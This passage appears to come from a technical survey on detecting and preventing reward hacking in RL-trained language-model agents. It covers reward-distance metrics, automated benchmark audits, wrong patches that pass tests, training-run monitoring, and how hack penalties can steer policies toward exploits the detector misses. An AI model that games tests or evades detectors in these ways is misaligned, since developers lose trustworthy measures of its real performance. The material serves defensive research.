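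The theorem on hackability implies that hardly any useful stand-in for the true reward will be at distance zero from it, so the size of the distance matters. That can be hard to measure. In a test on a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.9 between two rewards whose true distance was 0, probably because random errors in the estimate add up. The estimates still put the five rewards tested in the correct order. The theory covers only finite numbers of states and actions.

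*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticizes EPIC for including steps that could never happen, for which a learned reward may give meaningless values. EPIC and STARC are also harder to apply to rules for plans, because they compare rewards for single steps, while LCS depends on everything the policy has done so far. The state would therefore have to include the whole plan up to that point. Both methods also need a true reward to compare with, which Gleave and colleagues say is rarely available outside benchmarks.

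### Letting language models search for flaws

Since 2025, researchers have begun automating the search for bad rewards, mostly for coding agents. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, used an AI system to audit ten popular agent benchmarks. The system reported 219 flaws and obtained nearly perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving any tasks. On four benchmarks with sounder designs, repeated rounds of attack and repair cut the share of tasks the system could cheat on from nearly 100% to below 10%.

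The number of flaws an audit finds depends on the auditor, so a low number may mean only that the auditor was weak. Rajan asked two models to write wrong patches that would pass the tests of 49 programming tasks, then ran each patch next to the correct one to confirm that they behaved differently. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks and the newer Sonnet 5.5 on an average of 57.8%. Both could see part of the correct patch, which a policy in training normally can't. Without it, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 32.0%.

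The comparison with the correct patch was essential, because when Sonnet 5.5 couldn't see any of that patch, 31% of its supposed exploits turned out to be the correct solution. But a patch, like a plan, can behave differently from the reference and still be correct. Rajan examined 873 successful attempts that developers had used to train a coding model and found that 19.4% differed from the reference on a case described in the task. A model reviewed these differences and judged most of them harmless or unclear. It classed 6.9% of the 873 attempts as wrong solutions that the tests had rewarded.

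Automatic repairs need the same care. When a language model wrote new tests to block the exploits, 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result failed on the correct patch. Adding those tests to a reward would have replaced false accepts with false rejects. After a filter removed such tests, a judge model was still wrong in 38% of the cases that Rajan could settle by running the code. Each time it was wrong, the judge had approved a test that the exploit also passed.

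*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mainly addresses false rejects. Its system uses a language model to look for conflicts between a task's instructions, reference solution, scoring program and technical set-up. The most common fault was an incomplete instruction combined with scoring based on one reference solution, which penalized other valid approaches. In 50 biology tasks, experts had independently found 24 faults. Five models together found 20 of them (83.3%), while the best single model found 13 (54.2%). The audit cost less than $15.

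The five models also produced 383 reports, many of them duplicates or minor warnings, so experts still had to sort them. The system doesn't yet cover interactive tasks with tools, but a developer could try the same comparison on a household task by asking a model to look for conflicts between the request, the domain file, the goal and the reference plan.

### Watching a training run

Audits before training don't find everything. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports an audit of its environments before training, but describes the training itself as the real test. During the run, the developers merged 305 fixes across 114 collections of environment code. Some environments had revealed the answers to the policy, and others contained tasks with missing parts.

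The most useful warning sign of reward hacking is a reward that rises while an independent measure of success stays flat or falls. If the reward is LCS, the developer can run the policy's plans in a simulator every few hundred training steps and plot their success alongside the reward. Testing on new tasks with the same reward function isn't enough, because a hack can raise the reward there too, as it did in travel planning.

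The independent measure needs enough tasks to be informative. With 200 tasks and a success rate of about 50%, chance alone can move the result by 7 percentage points in either direction. A developer who checks only 50 tasks could miss a drop of more than 10 points.

Reading rollouts reveals behaviour that the metrics don't capture, but a small sample can miss rare behaviour. If 2% of rollouts contain a certain exploit, a random sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of about 150 has a 95% chance. The developer can save time by starting with rollouts where the reward and the independent measure disagree, and with those that score unusually high for their length.

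Falling diversity is also a warning sign. The developer can track the number of different plans in each group, how often the policy uses each tool, and how much the plans vary in length. In the TIER experiments, the overuse of safe tools was visible in the training logs through this kind of tracking. In the apple and cup example, plan A may disappear because the reward penalizes it, or harmlessly, because a policy can settle on plan R by chance when both score the same. The developer can check which by scoring A directly.

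Developers can also test a policy by planting a loophole, as *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) does in test environments where a program can reliably detect whether an agent uses it. For a planning agent, the loophole might be a fake tool that reports success without doing anything. Developers should keep these environments out of training, where using the loophole would earn a reward. The test shows how readily a policy uses a loophole it finds, but not whether the real reward has one.

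### When a check becomes part of the reward

Developers may want to penalize an exploit once they can detect it. In the training of *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), an automated grader set the reward of confirmed hacks to zero before the trainer calculated the advantages. The share of rollouts with a confirmed hack stayed below 2% throughout training. Removing the reward keeps the policy from learning exploits that the grader recognises. But the grader can no longer provide independent evidence of how much hacking remains, because the policy has been trained to avoid whatever the grader detects.

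A low rate of detected hacks can mean that the policy has stopped cheating or that it cheats in ways the detector misses. Suppose a policy uses one exploit in 18% of its rollouts, which the detector catches nine times out of ten, and another in 2%, which it catches once in ten. The detector flags 16.4% of all rollouts. If flagged rollouts get no reward, the first exploit is rarely rewarded, while the second nearly always is. After further training, the first may have disappeared and the second may have grown to 15% of rollouts, of which the detector catches only a tenth, so it flags 1.5% of all rollouts. These numbers are invented, and nothing in *MiMo-V2.6* suggests that this happened there.

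Repairing the environment is safer than penalizing detected hacks because it stops the exploit in every rollout, including those the detector would have missed. *MiMo-V2.6* also did this, regularly auditing stored rollouts to find weaknesses. But neither approach stops exploits that no audit has found, so the developer also needs a check that never affects the reward, such as a second simulator, a different detector, or people reading a random sample.

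Even that measure loses some of its independence if the developer uses it to choose between rewards or training runs. Suppose 20 policies all have a true success rate of 50%, and the developer tests each one on 200 tasks. The best result will be about 57% on average, just by chance. To estimate the chosen policy's true success rate, the developer has to test it again on tasks that weren't used to choose it.
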